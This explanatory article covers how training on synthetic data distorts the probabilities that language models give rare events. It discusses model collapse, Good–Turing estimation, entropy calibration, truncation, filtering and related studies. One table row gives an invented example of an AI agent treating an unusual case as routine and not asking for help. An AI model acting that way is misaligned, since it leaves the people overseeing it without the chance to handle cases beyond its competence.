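# Calibration on rare events in foundation models trained on synthetic data

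## Rare events, calibration and training on synthetic data

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind; others generate images or forecast time series. Most of them learn probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and it generates text by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Training pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data, so the probability a model assigns to an event depends heavily on how often the event appears there.

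More and more training data is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it. Human data is training data that did not come from a model; for images, measurements and records, it is usually called real data. A round is a cycle in which a model produces data and a later model trains on it. Errors can pass from one model to the next in this way. For example, if the first model mentions a rare machine fault half as often as the fault occurs, a second model cannot recover the true rate from the first model's output.

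The effect of several rounds of training on synthetic data depends on whether the older data is kept. Under replacement, each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, so later models train on no human data. Under accumulation, the new data is added to the old, so the human data stays in the training set but its share shrinks. If every round adds as much synthetic data as there was human data at the start, the human share is one half after one round and one fifth after four. Researchers use the two regimes as experimental set-ups, and commercial training fits neither exactly.

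Model collapse broadly refers to the degradation that training on model outputs can cause, but the term has at least eight definitions in the research literature. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of its distribution, often with no visible drop in average performance. In late collapse, it loses most of its variety and begins to confuse things that used to be distinct.

### How much synthetic data current training uses

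*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, gives an unusually full account of six open language models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Four of the six share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the team counts about 10 trillion of these, a little under half, as synthetic. Two earlier models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, generated most of the synthetic text. Both generated solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B also generated 259 million programming tasks and wrote 1.1 billion documents from retrieved web pages. The synthetic share may be higher than half, because the corpus also includes part of Nemotron-CC, a public web collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and about three quarters of the tokens the team kept from it are synthetic.

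The team did not verify most of this material. Nobody checked the mathematics solutions against reference answers or ran the generated code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, so its few bad tokens amount to ordinary label noise. This is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but it does not apply to cases that the writing models seldom produce, because the documents are missing. The team treats lack of variety as a separate danger and tested for it by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses better. Its final pipeline came close to natural web text and code on this measure. However, compression detects repetition, and a varied corpus can still contain rare events at the wrong frequency.

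Other developers report similar proportions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens as part of curating the model's 20-trillion-token training mix. If all of those tokens were included, they make up about two fifths of the mix. *It's All Training* (2026) presents an open training corpus that is entirely synthetic, though it was derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

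Shares like these combine very different kinds of data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian search company Yandex, distinguishes semi-synthetic data, such as web pages that a model has rewritten, from fully synthetic data, where a model makes up both the task and the solution. A rewritten page about an obscure accident is still about that accident, even if the model drops an odd detail. In fully synthetic data, the model's own probabilities have much more influence over which cases appear. Of DatologyAI's 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text, so the headline figure overstates how closed the training loop is.

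Synthetic data also moves between companies. Roughly 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens for *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, which mixes filtered human text with synthetic text. NVIDIA's own *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together supplied about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, but the paper gives no separate figure for the synthetic part. NVIDIA used a large Qwen3 model for some of its legal data. In practice, then, a round rarely consists of one model training on its own output. The model that generates the text and the model that learns from it often belong to different developers, and the second developer may not know in detail how the first generated the text.

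The companies with the strongest models disclose less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources that providers must cover in their public summaries of training data, but the form asks for total sizes only in broad ranges, and the top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for the new model, which documents one round of training from one model series to its successor. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions synthetic text and images, some from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Neither company states what share of its training data is synthetic.

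Besides using synthetic data deliberately, developers pick up AI-written text by accident when they crawl the web, and no figures are available for how much. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra extends to May 2026 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 to July 2026, years after chatbots came into general use. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for screening a corpus before training in *SynthSentry*, and argue that curators must presume any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. It is also unclear how much harm this does, since contamination caused no loss of accuracy in their own small fine-tuning test. A developer who commissions synthetic data can choose the model that writes it, filter the result and decide how much to include. With accidental data, the developer cannot even hold the share of human text steady, because nobody has marked which text is human. Only text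 from before generative models spread is reasonably safe from contamination, so Myakala and colleagues take their reference sample from that period.

Current practice looks closer to the accumulation regime. The K2 Team kept the natural text from its previous model's corpus and added two more web crawls, but it describes the growth in synthetic data as the bigger change. So the human data is still there, but the synthetic data is growing faster.

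### Calibration and the tail

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% turn out wet. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give the condition for a model's answers as

Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t, for every t between 0 and 1,

where S is the model's confidence in an answer and C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A calibrated model still makes mistakes. At 70% confidence it gets three answers in ten wrong, and a user who knows this can plan for it.

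To check calibration, an evaluator groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions.

| Confidence group | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 60–80% | 300 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
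| 95–100% | 200 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such a table into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of predictions in the group that are correct, and conf(b) is the group's average confidence. For the table, the sum is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.054, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5.4 percentage points on average. Confidence exceeds accuracy in all four groups, so the model is overconfident in each.

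A tail event is an outcome of low probability, and the tail is all such outcomes together. The tail may matter even when each event in it is negligible. If 10,000 different mishaps each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, a mishap should occur in about one case in ten. Tail calibration is calibration judged only on rare or extreme outcomes, and statisticians have also defined it formally. When a model gives a flood or a bad drug reaction a probability of 1 in 1,000, the event should happen in about one of every thousand such cases.

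Poor calibration on rare events can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,500, so it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 in 1,500. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the precaution averts 1.5 in losses on average, more than it costs. A model that estimates the probability at 1 in 2,000 would put that benefit at only 0.75 and advise against the precaution. Over 10,000 such decisions, a user who follows this advice saves 10,000 in precautions but suffers about ten losses, totaling 15,000.

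Some errors of this size do no harm. If the model had instead overestimated the probability at 1 in 500, the advice would still have been right. A user with 5,000 at stake would take the precaution on either figure, because their break-even point is 1 in 5,000. Underestimates hurt people whose break-even point lies between the model's probability and the true one, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance who they are.

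The mistake also barely affects ordinary scores. Both models give "no loss" by far the higher probability, so their accuracy is the same. The mistaken model puts that probability at 99.95% when it should be 99.90%, and this gap of 0.0005 is less than a hundredth of the ECE in the table above.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" refers to two failures, which writers on rare events often conflate. The first is underestimating the probability of a rare outcome when the input is ordinary. For example, one in a thousand patients with a common complaint has a dangerous cause, but the model estimates one in two thousand. The second is giving a wrong answer with high confidence when the input itself is unusual, as when a patient has an uncommon disease and the model diagnoses a different one with 95% confidence.

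The two failures require different tests. To find the first, an evaluator has to count how often the rare outcome occurs in a very large number of ordinary cases. To find the second, the evaluator can use a modest collection of unusual cases and compare the model's confidence and accuracy on each. A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model that correctly gives the dangerous cause a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still misread the symptoms of the uncommon disease. Learning to express doubt about strange inputs also doesn't teach a model how often they occur.

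Hu and colleagues help to distinguish the two by describing four facets of miscalibration. The facets differ in what an evaluator examines and in the standard it should meet. The last column of the table adds an invented rare-event example of each.

| Facet | What the evaluator examines | The standard | Rare-event case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Outcomes that the model samples | A distribution stated in the prompt | Asked to simulate a fault with a 1% chance, the model produces it in 0.2% of runs |
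| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | A wrong diagnosis of an uncommon disease, at 95% confidence |
| Distributional | The spread of outputs over valid options | A reference distribution for the task or population | A thousand generated case histories with hardly an uncommon disease among them |
| Metacognitive | An estimate of competence, or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit | An AI agent handles an unusual case as routine and does not ask for help |

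Assigning too little probability to a rare outcome is mostly a distributional failure, or a probabilistic one if the prompt states the right frequency. Being too certain about an unusual input is a semantic failure, and it becomes a metacognitive one once the model has to decide whether to act or hand the case to someone else. These categories can overlap. If the model states an underestimate such as "1 in 2,000" directly, instead of revealing it through what it generates, the error is a wrong claim and closer to a semantic failure. Hu and colleagues allow for such overlaps and present the scheme as a diagnostic tool, without claiming that miscalibration is the only cause of the failures it classifies.

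They also collect evidence that the facets diverge in real models. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, Llama-2-13B-chat put more than 60% of its probability on 5. Models told in the prompt that a coin has, say, a 0.7 chance of heads can repeat the figure correctly but sample from probabilities that don't match it. On the semantic side, models make things up more often about rare medical conditions, for which training data is scarce.

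The coin result matters for synthetic data because a later model learns the frequencies in an earlier model's samples, not the probabilities the earlier model would state if asked. The models that write the data may be poorly suited to getting those frequencies right. Hu and colleagues report that base models, which have been trained only on raw text, are often well calibrated, but that the later training that makes them helpful and safe tends to degrade calibration and narrow their output. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B have both had this later training. The K2 Team found a harmless symptom in GPT-OSS-120B, which ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team could find and remove the phrase, but searching the data would not reveal rare cases that the model failed to write.

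Developers' reports on the models that write synthetic data seldom include evidence about calibration. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in later reports on major models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

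## What a model learns about rare events from another model's samples

A model trained on synthetic data learns from only a finite sample of what the earlier model could have produced. Common events appear in the sample at close to the right frequency. Many rare events don't appear at all, so the new model has to assign them probabilities without counts to base them on.

### What a finite sample leaves out

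If an event has probability p on each draw, the chance that it is absent from n independent draws is

(1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how many different strings a text should contain, but the formula applies to any event. Suppose the earlier model mentions a machine fault in one out of 1,000 maintenance reports on average. A sample of 1,000 reports then has a 37% chance of never mentioning the fault. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 reports and below 1% with 5,000. A single mention is still too little to estimate the frequency well. An estimate with a typical error of 10% requires around 100 mentions, and so about 100,000 reports.

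A sample may miss any one rare event by chance, and when there are thousands of rare events, it is practically certain to miss some. In the earlier example, 10,000 mishaps each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and together make up a tenth of all cases. About 3,700 of them never appear in a sample of 100,000 cases. Their combined probability is 3.7%, so about one new case in 27 would involve a mishap that the sample doesn't contain. A learner that copied the sample's frequencies would give these mishaps zero probability. It would give the correct probability to another 3,700, which appeared once, and at least double the true probability to the remaining 2,600. The total would still come to about 10%, because the overestimates would offset the missing probability.

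With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, but it is still possible to estimate how much is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen events is

N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample. In the example, about 3,700 mishaps appear once in 100,000 cases, which gives the correct 3.7%. The reason is that an event has a chance of np(1 − p)^(n−1) of appearing exactly once. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the event's probability multiplied by the chance that n − 1 draws miss it. Added up over all events, this is the probability that one would expect to be missing after n − 1 draws.

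The estimate works for any distribution, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that keeps the error below 1.6 percentage points for 100,000 draws, with 95% confidence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell applied the estimate to a corpus of web text in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). They found that even after more than 10 million strings of three or more words, there was a significant chance that the next string would be new.

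The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the missing events, but it doesn't identify them or show how to divide the probability among them. A model that divides it badly will produce falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for unseen facts of this kind, but it can't distinguish them from plausible inventions, so it should generate false statements at least about as often as the Good–Turing estimate indicates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats this result as a way to estimate rates of false statements from the training data, provided the model is well enough calibrated.

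A developer can therefore reduce falsehoods by making calibration worse. In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements, while miscalibration rose. The extra probability for familiar examples has to come from unfamiliar ones, some of which are true facts that the sample missed.

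### A test with known probabilities

Neural language models can give a sensible probability to a new sentence by drawing on what they have learned from other sentences. LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a park pond filled with Diet Coke. That sentence has probably never occurred before, but it is far more likely than a string of scrambled words. It is hard to check whether models get such probabilities right, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

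LeBrun and colleagues therefore made a language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained GPT-2-medium, a design that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language. They drew a million sentences from this source model and trained new models on them, some with GPT-2 designs and one with an older design called an LSTM. They then drew another 500,000 sentences and compared the two models' probabilities for each sentence x:

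error(x) = log p_new(x) − log p_source(x)

A negative error means that the new model underestimates the sentence's probability. With natural logarithms, an error of −0.69 means that the model gives the sentence half the probability it should. The researchers intended the source model as a stand-in for human language, but their design is also a single round of training in which synthetic data replaces real data and the true probabilities are known.

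The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. This pattern is more informative than the average underestimate, because any imperfect model must, on average, underestimate sentences drawn from the source. Over such sentences, the average error equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative.

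One possible explanation for that pattern is length, since rare sentences tend to be long and small errors on each token add up. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by the number of tokens. The real errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so length explains only part of the pattern.

After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2-medium gave training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were. Its error on new sentences never reached zero, and the difference in error between rare and common ones stayed about the same.

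The researchers trained GPT-2-medium on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences, 30 million in total. Its perplexity, a standard score where lower is better, fell from 25.4 to 21.6. The underestimation shrank at first, then leveled off for most of the distribution. GPT-2-large did only slightly better, with a perplexity of 21.3, and models already trained on human text showed the same pattern.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to the size of the error. The sentences had at most 128 tokens each, so the largest run used under 4 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the K2 Team's corpus. The leveling-off may also depend on the training settings, and it is weak evidence of where the error would settle in a current model.

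The new models did not overestimate common sentences, so the missing probability had gone elsewhere. The researchers damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens, which produced 15 million sequences. As the changes mounted, the GPT-2-medium model from the largest run soon began to overestimate the damaged sequences. When a well-formed sentence and a garbled one were equally improbable under the source model, the new model would give too little probability to the first and too much to the second, so much of the probability in its tail was misplaced.

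LeBrun and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more predictable when low and more random when high. They made four languages this way, and the less varied ones led to worse underestimation of rare events. This is a reason for concern about synthetic data, because the later training that makes models helpful also tends to narrow their output. The comparison is only with the narrowed source, so any rare cases the source itself has lost would add to the underestimation.

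The experiment tests sentences, which limits what it shows about rare events. People can describe one accident in many ways, and the probability that a model mentions it is the sum of the probabilities of all those descriptions. A new model could underestimate most of them and still mention the accident at the right rate if it overestimated a few others. However, garbled text describes no accident, so when the model shifts probability to it, the model probably underestimates some real events. LeBrun and colleagues did not measure by how much. They also acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a human one, although they expect this to make it easier to learn.

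### Later tests

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*. They trained a new model on 10,000 sentences generated by an LSTM that had learned from image captions. The new model underestimated the probability of real samples and overestimated the probability of damaged ones.

Ji and colleagues trace this to the usual training objective, which maximizes the probability of the training data. The penalty for giving a real example almost no probability is enormous, while the penalty for giving a little probability to nonsense is small. A model that can't fit everything will therefore spread its probability too widely. They tried an objective that gives less weight to examples to which the model assigns low probability. The source model then assigned higher probability to the new model's output,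 and the new model's average fit to unseen real sentences stayed about the same. But a model can assign low probability to both noisy examples and rare true ones, and the average fit doesn't show whether the fit to the rare true ones got worse.

*Transparency at the Source* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) reports a better fit. The researchers used a grammar with 2.5 million rules, each with a known probability, to generate 7.5 million sentences. A small GPT-2 model trained on these sentences reached a perplexity of 192.8, compared with a best possible score of 183.1. Models of this type also kept improving with more data.

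This is evidence that a new model can come close to its source overall, but the test left out much of the tail. The researchers replaced every word that appeared fewer than five times in the training data with a placeholder and skipped the placeholders when scoring. The model's vocabulary had 23,921 words, while the grammar had 54,497. The model could fit the remaining words closely and still make large errors on the rarest words.

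### Entropy calibration

If a model gives too much probability to garbled text, its output should be too random overall. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this in much larger models. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a model is about its own output. Log loss measures how badly the model predicts human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

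E[−log p̂(Ŷ)] = E[−log p̂(Y)]

Here p̂ is the model's probability, Ŷ is text the model generates, and Y is human text. If entropy exceeds log loss, the model is underconfident and its output tends to be incoherent, while if entropy is lower than log loss, the model is overconfident and its output tends to be repetitive.

The measure extends ordinary calibration from single answers to whole texts, and it is just as insensitive to a single rare event. In the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 loss that a model puts at 1 in 2,000, the model's entropy is 0.0043 and its log loss is 0.0081, in natural-log units. The gap of 0.0038 correctly indicates overconfidence, but ordinary generated text has an entropy of about 2.5 per token, so averaging would hide an error this small. Excess probability on nonsense can also cancel out a shortage on real rare events.

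Cao and colleagues begin with a simplified argument for why such errors should persist as models grow. Each token that a language model generates becomes context for the next. They assume the model behaves normally until it generates a token that it saw only once in training, after which the unfamiliar context makes its output more random. The chance of generating such a token at each step is the share of the training data made up of items seen once, which is the Good–Turing estimate again. When this chance is small, entropy rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

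How fast this share falls depends on the shape of the tail. Assume that the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The items likely to appear exactly once in m draws are those with a probability of about 1/m, and they have ranks of around m^(1/α). The number of such items therefore also grows as m^(1/α), and dividing by m gives

share seen once ∝ m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousand times as much data cuts the share to a tenth. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and more data hardly helps, because larger samples keep adding new rare items. Word frequencies in ordinary text have an α of about 1. The argument treats text as independent draws of single tokens, and Cao and colleagues have to assume that ideas and topics have similarly heavy tails.

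They tested the prediction on mostly base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions, for up to 1,024 tokens. They measured calibration error as the gap between entropy and log loss, and fitted an exponent for how it changes with model size.

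| Data | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take 10^10 times as much data, if data and model size grow together. The newer families would need about 50 million times as much at −0.13, which is still impractical, but only about 700 times as much for code at −0.35. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models benefited from a late phase of training on cleaner and less diverse data. If so, the improvement may have little to do with rare events, since less diverse data could make a model's output more orderly without teaching it anything about them.

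The exponents are rough. Llama 2 contributes only three model sizes, and three datasets are too few to establish the link with α, as the researchers acknowledge. The argument is also about the amount of data, but the experiment varied model size, and the Pythia models all trained on the same data. The results support the view that increasing model size fixes this problem slowly for text, but they don't give a reliable rate for the models of late 2026.

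### Errors in either direction

The base models in these tests had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. The usual remedy is to lower the temperature during generation or to use truncation, which cuts off the least likely tokens. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature, entropy fell but log loss on human text rose, so the models covered the range of human writing less well.

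Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception because instruction tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but the researchers suspect that the software split its text into tokens incorrectly. They also prove that a model could in principle reach the right entropy without raising log loss. Their procedure would adjust each candidate token's probability according to how random the text after it is likely to be, but it isn't practical because it requires a separate predictor for every token at every step.

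Synthetic data can therefore start out too random or too predictable, depending on the model that wrote it. A base model is likely to write text that is too random, though the GPT-2 experiments suggest that real rare events can still get too little probability. A large instruction-tuned model is more likely to write text that is too predictable. Cao and colleagues did not test the two models that wrote most of the K2 Team's synthetic text, but data from models of that kind is more likely to start out overconfident.

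The new model's own error then comes on top of the earlier model's. For any event, the two add up on a logarithmic scale:

log(p_new / p_true) = log(p_new / p_source) + log(p_source / p_true)

LeBrun and colleagues measured the first term on the right, and entropy calibration gives some indication of the second for text as a whole. If a fault occurs in 1 case in 1,000, the source model may estimate its rate at 1 in 2,000, and a new model that halves that estimate will give 1 in 4,000. If the source had instead overestimated the rate at 1 in 500, the same halving would give the correct answer by accident. A developer who compares the new model only with its source would find the same error in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires real data on how often the fault occurs, and this data is needed even more when the new model generates the data for another round.

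## How generation settings and filters remove rare cases

Developers of synthetic datasets usually make the model's output less random during generation and then discard whatever fails a check, so the data seldom matches the model's original probabilities. Both steps tend to improve the average document, but either can remove rare cases that the model had learned correctly.

### Truncation and temperature

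Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely next tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 0.95 removes roughly the bottom 5% of the distribution at every step, and generating more text doesn't restore it.

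Temperature makes rare options rarer without ruling them out. A temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales:

q_i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose the i-th most common option has a probability proportional to i^(−β). Sampling at temperature τ makes that probability proportional to i^(−β/τ). If τ is below 1, β/τ is larger than β, so the probabilities fall off faster and the tail gets thinner. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect.

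With β = 1.5 and τ = 0.8, the exponent rises from 1.5 to 1.875. The table compares the effect of this increase on an unlimited list of options with the effect of truncation.

| Setting | Most common option | Option at rank 1,000 | All options beyond rank 1,000 | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38% | 1 in 83,000 | 2.4% | all |
| Temperature 0.8 | 56% | 1 in 750,000 | 0.15% | all |
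| Top-p 0.95 | 40% | 0 | 0 | about 234 |
| Temperature 0.8, then top-p 0.95 | 59% | 0 | 0 | about 18 |

The lower temperature alone cuts the probability at rank 1,000 to a ninth. Combining it with top-p removes many more rare options than either setting alone, because the lower temperature first shifts probability toward the most likely options, and top-p then needs fewer options to reach 95%.

The settings also differ in their effects over several rounds. Suppose each new model learned exactly the distribution that the last one generated from. Top-k with the same k would remove nothing after the first round. Top-p at 0.95 would cut up to another 5% of the remaining probability each round, leaving only 12 options after five rounds. Those 12 originally had 78% of the probability. The effect of temperature would also compound, and three rounds at 0.8 would raise the exponent from 1.5 to about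 2.9.

These figures apply to rare tokens, but a rare event can often be described without them. A maintenance report can describe an unusual fault in ordinary words, so the fault can still appear after truncation. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) simulated sequences of 100 tokens and found that cutting off unlikely tokens thinned the tail of the distribution over whole sequences, much as a lower temperature would. Truncation removes an event completely only if every way of describing it needs a token that has been cut off.

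Developers have good reason to use these settings, because base models tend to generate text that is too random, as the work on entropy calibration found, and some of the probability in their tails belongs to garbled text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared the settings over nine rounds of replacement. In each round they took the original GPT-2 or SmolLM2, a newer small model, and trained it further on continuations that the previous round's model had written for Wikipedia passages. Perplexity on human text started at 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2. Human text scores 88.8 on the diversity measure, which falls when text repeats itself.

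| Setting | GPT-2 perplexity after nine rounds | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity after nine rounds | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |

Plain sampling was clearly best for SmolLM2, but it gave GPT-2 the worst perplexity of the four. It also made GPT-2's output more varied than human text and very unlike it. The models likely differed because GPT-2's tail contained more nonsense, so truncation removed mostly errors, whereas SmolLM2's tail was worth keeping. If so, the case for truncation gets weaker as models improve. However, the experiment measured average fit and repetition, not whether the models gave rare events the right probability.

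### Why more synthetic data stops helping

Dohmatob and colleagues also developed the founding theory of how a shortened tail affects the next model. Their simplest learner only memorizes. It faces questions with one correct answer each, where the i-th most common question has a probability proportional to i^(−β), and it answers correctly only if the question appeared in its training data. Its test error is therefore the total probability of the questions it has not seen. If the synthetic data stops at rank k and the learner trains on T examples of it, the error is approximately

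Σ_{i>k} p_i + Σ_{i≤k} p_i (1 − p_i)^T

The first sum covers questions that the synthetic data can't contain, and it shrinks in proportion to k^(−(β−1)). The second covers questions that the sample missed by chance, and it shrinks in proportion to T^(−(1−1/β)). More synthetic data reduces only the second sum, so the error levels off once T is well above k^β. With β = 1.5 and a cut at rank 1,000, k^β is about 32,000, and the error can't fall below the 2.4% in the table above.

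A lower temperature slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the tail's exponent rises from β to β′, the error shrinks as T^(−(β−1)/β′). In the earlier example, cutting the error tenfold would take about 5,600 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues implies that the tail narrows at temperatures below 1 and with larger exponents, and their experiments used a temperature of 0.9, but their text describes the opposite.

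Even without truncation, a generating model trained on T₀ examples will not have seen most questions whose probability is far below 1/T₀. The effective cutoff is therefore near rank T₀^(1/β), or about 10,000 for a million examples and β = 1.5, though the real boundary is gradual.

When each round replaces the last and draws T₀ examples, the error after n rounds is roughly proportional to

T^(−c) + n × T₀^(−c), with c = 1 − 1/β

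In an informal result from Dohmatob and colleagues, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a million examples per round and β = 1.5, each round adds about one percentage point, ignoring constants. The true growth may be slower, because the result counts the same loss for every round even though earlier rounds have already removed some of what a later round would miss. The extra error matters little if the earlier models trained on far more data than the final one.

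If a share π of the training examples is real, the plateau ends and the error starts to fall again once T exceeds roughly k^β / π. In the example with a cut at rank 1,000, a real share of 2% ends the plateau at about 1.6 million examples, of which 32,000 are real. The total amount of real data matters more than its share, because the learner has to find the missing questions in the real data. The result applies to questions with one correct answer, where seeing a case once is enough. A probability estimate would still be too low, because an event found only in the real 2% is a fiftieth as common in the mix as it should be.

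A developer could also buy real data for the tail. Dohmatob and colleagues show that this data should start just beyond the point where the synthetic data stops, and they call data from much deeper in the tail worthless. This is true of the long-run rate of improvement but too strong as practical advice. If the synthetic data stops at rank 1,000 and the purchased data starts at rank 2,000, the error can still fall from 2.4% to about 0.7%, which is the total probability of the questions between those ranks.

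They tested the theory on small transformers trained to compute the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers. Large GCDs are rare: the probability of a GCD of k is proportional to k^(−2). After 300 million examples written in base 10, a model correctly predicted 13 of the GCDs up to 100. For the others, it usually output the largest common divisor it had learned, such as 10 instead of 70 for the pair 140 and 210. New models trained on these outputs still predicted only 13 GCDs correctly after a billion examples, while models trained on correct answers predicted 31.

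The synthetic answers were better for short training runs, perhaps because they left out the hard cases. In base 1000, models trained on them had learned 22 GCDs after 60 million examples, compared with 13 for models trained on correct answers. A developer who ran only a short test would have preferred the synthetic data. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, models generally learned new GCDs later when the synthetic share was larger. With 73% synthetic data, no model learned a GCD that the generating model had not learned, though the researchers had to stop most runs at about 3 billion examples.

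The GCD errors show that a rare case can stay in the data under the wrong label. The pair 140 and 210 was still present, but with the answer to a more common kind of problem. A medical dataset could pair the symptoms of an uncommon disease with the diagnosis of a common one. The next model would learn the wrong answer, and counting rare inputs would not reveal the problem.

For language, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B further on 2.2 million Wikipedia passages and had it rewrite the last 32 tokens of each, with top-p and temperature both at 0.9. They then trained the original Llama-2-7B on this output and repeated the process. Additional data improved the model less with each round, and mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Because they used both settings throughout, the effect of each is unknown in this experiment. In simpler simulations, the damage was mild with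 plain sampling and much worse with either a top-p or a temperature of 0.9.

### What filters reject

After generation, a developer may run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, have another model grade the writing, or keep the items that most resemble a set of real examples. A filter changes the frequency of a rare case whenever it accepts that case at a different rate from the others. If the case has a share p of the output, and the filter accepts a fraction a_r of such cases and a_c of the rest, its new share is

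p × a_r / (p × a_r + (1 − p) × a_c)

Suppose a fault appears in 1 report out of 1,000, and the filter passes 40% of the reports that mention it but 80% of the others. The fault then appears in about 1 report out of 2,000. If the next model learns this rate and the same filter is applied to its reports, the rate falls to about 1 in 4,000.

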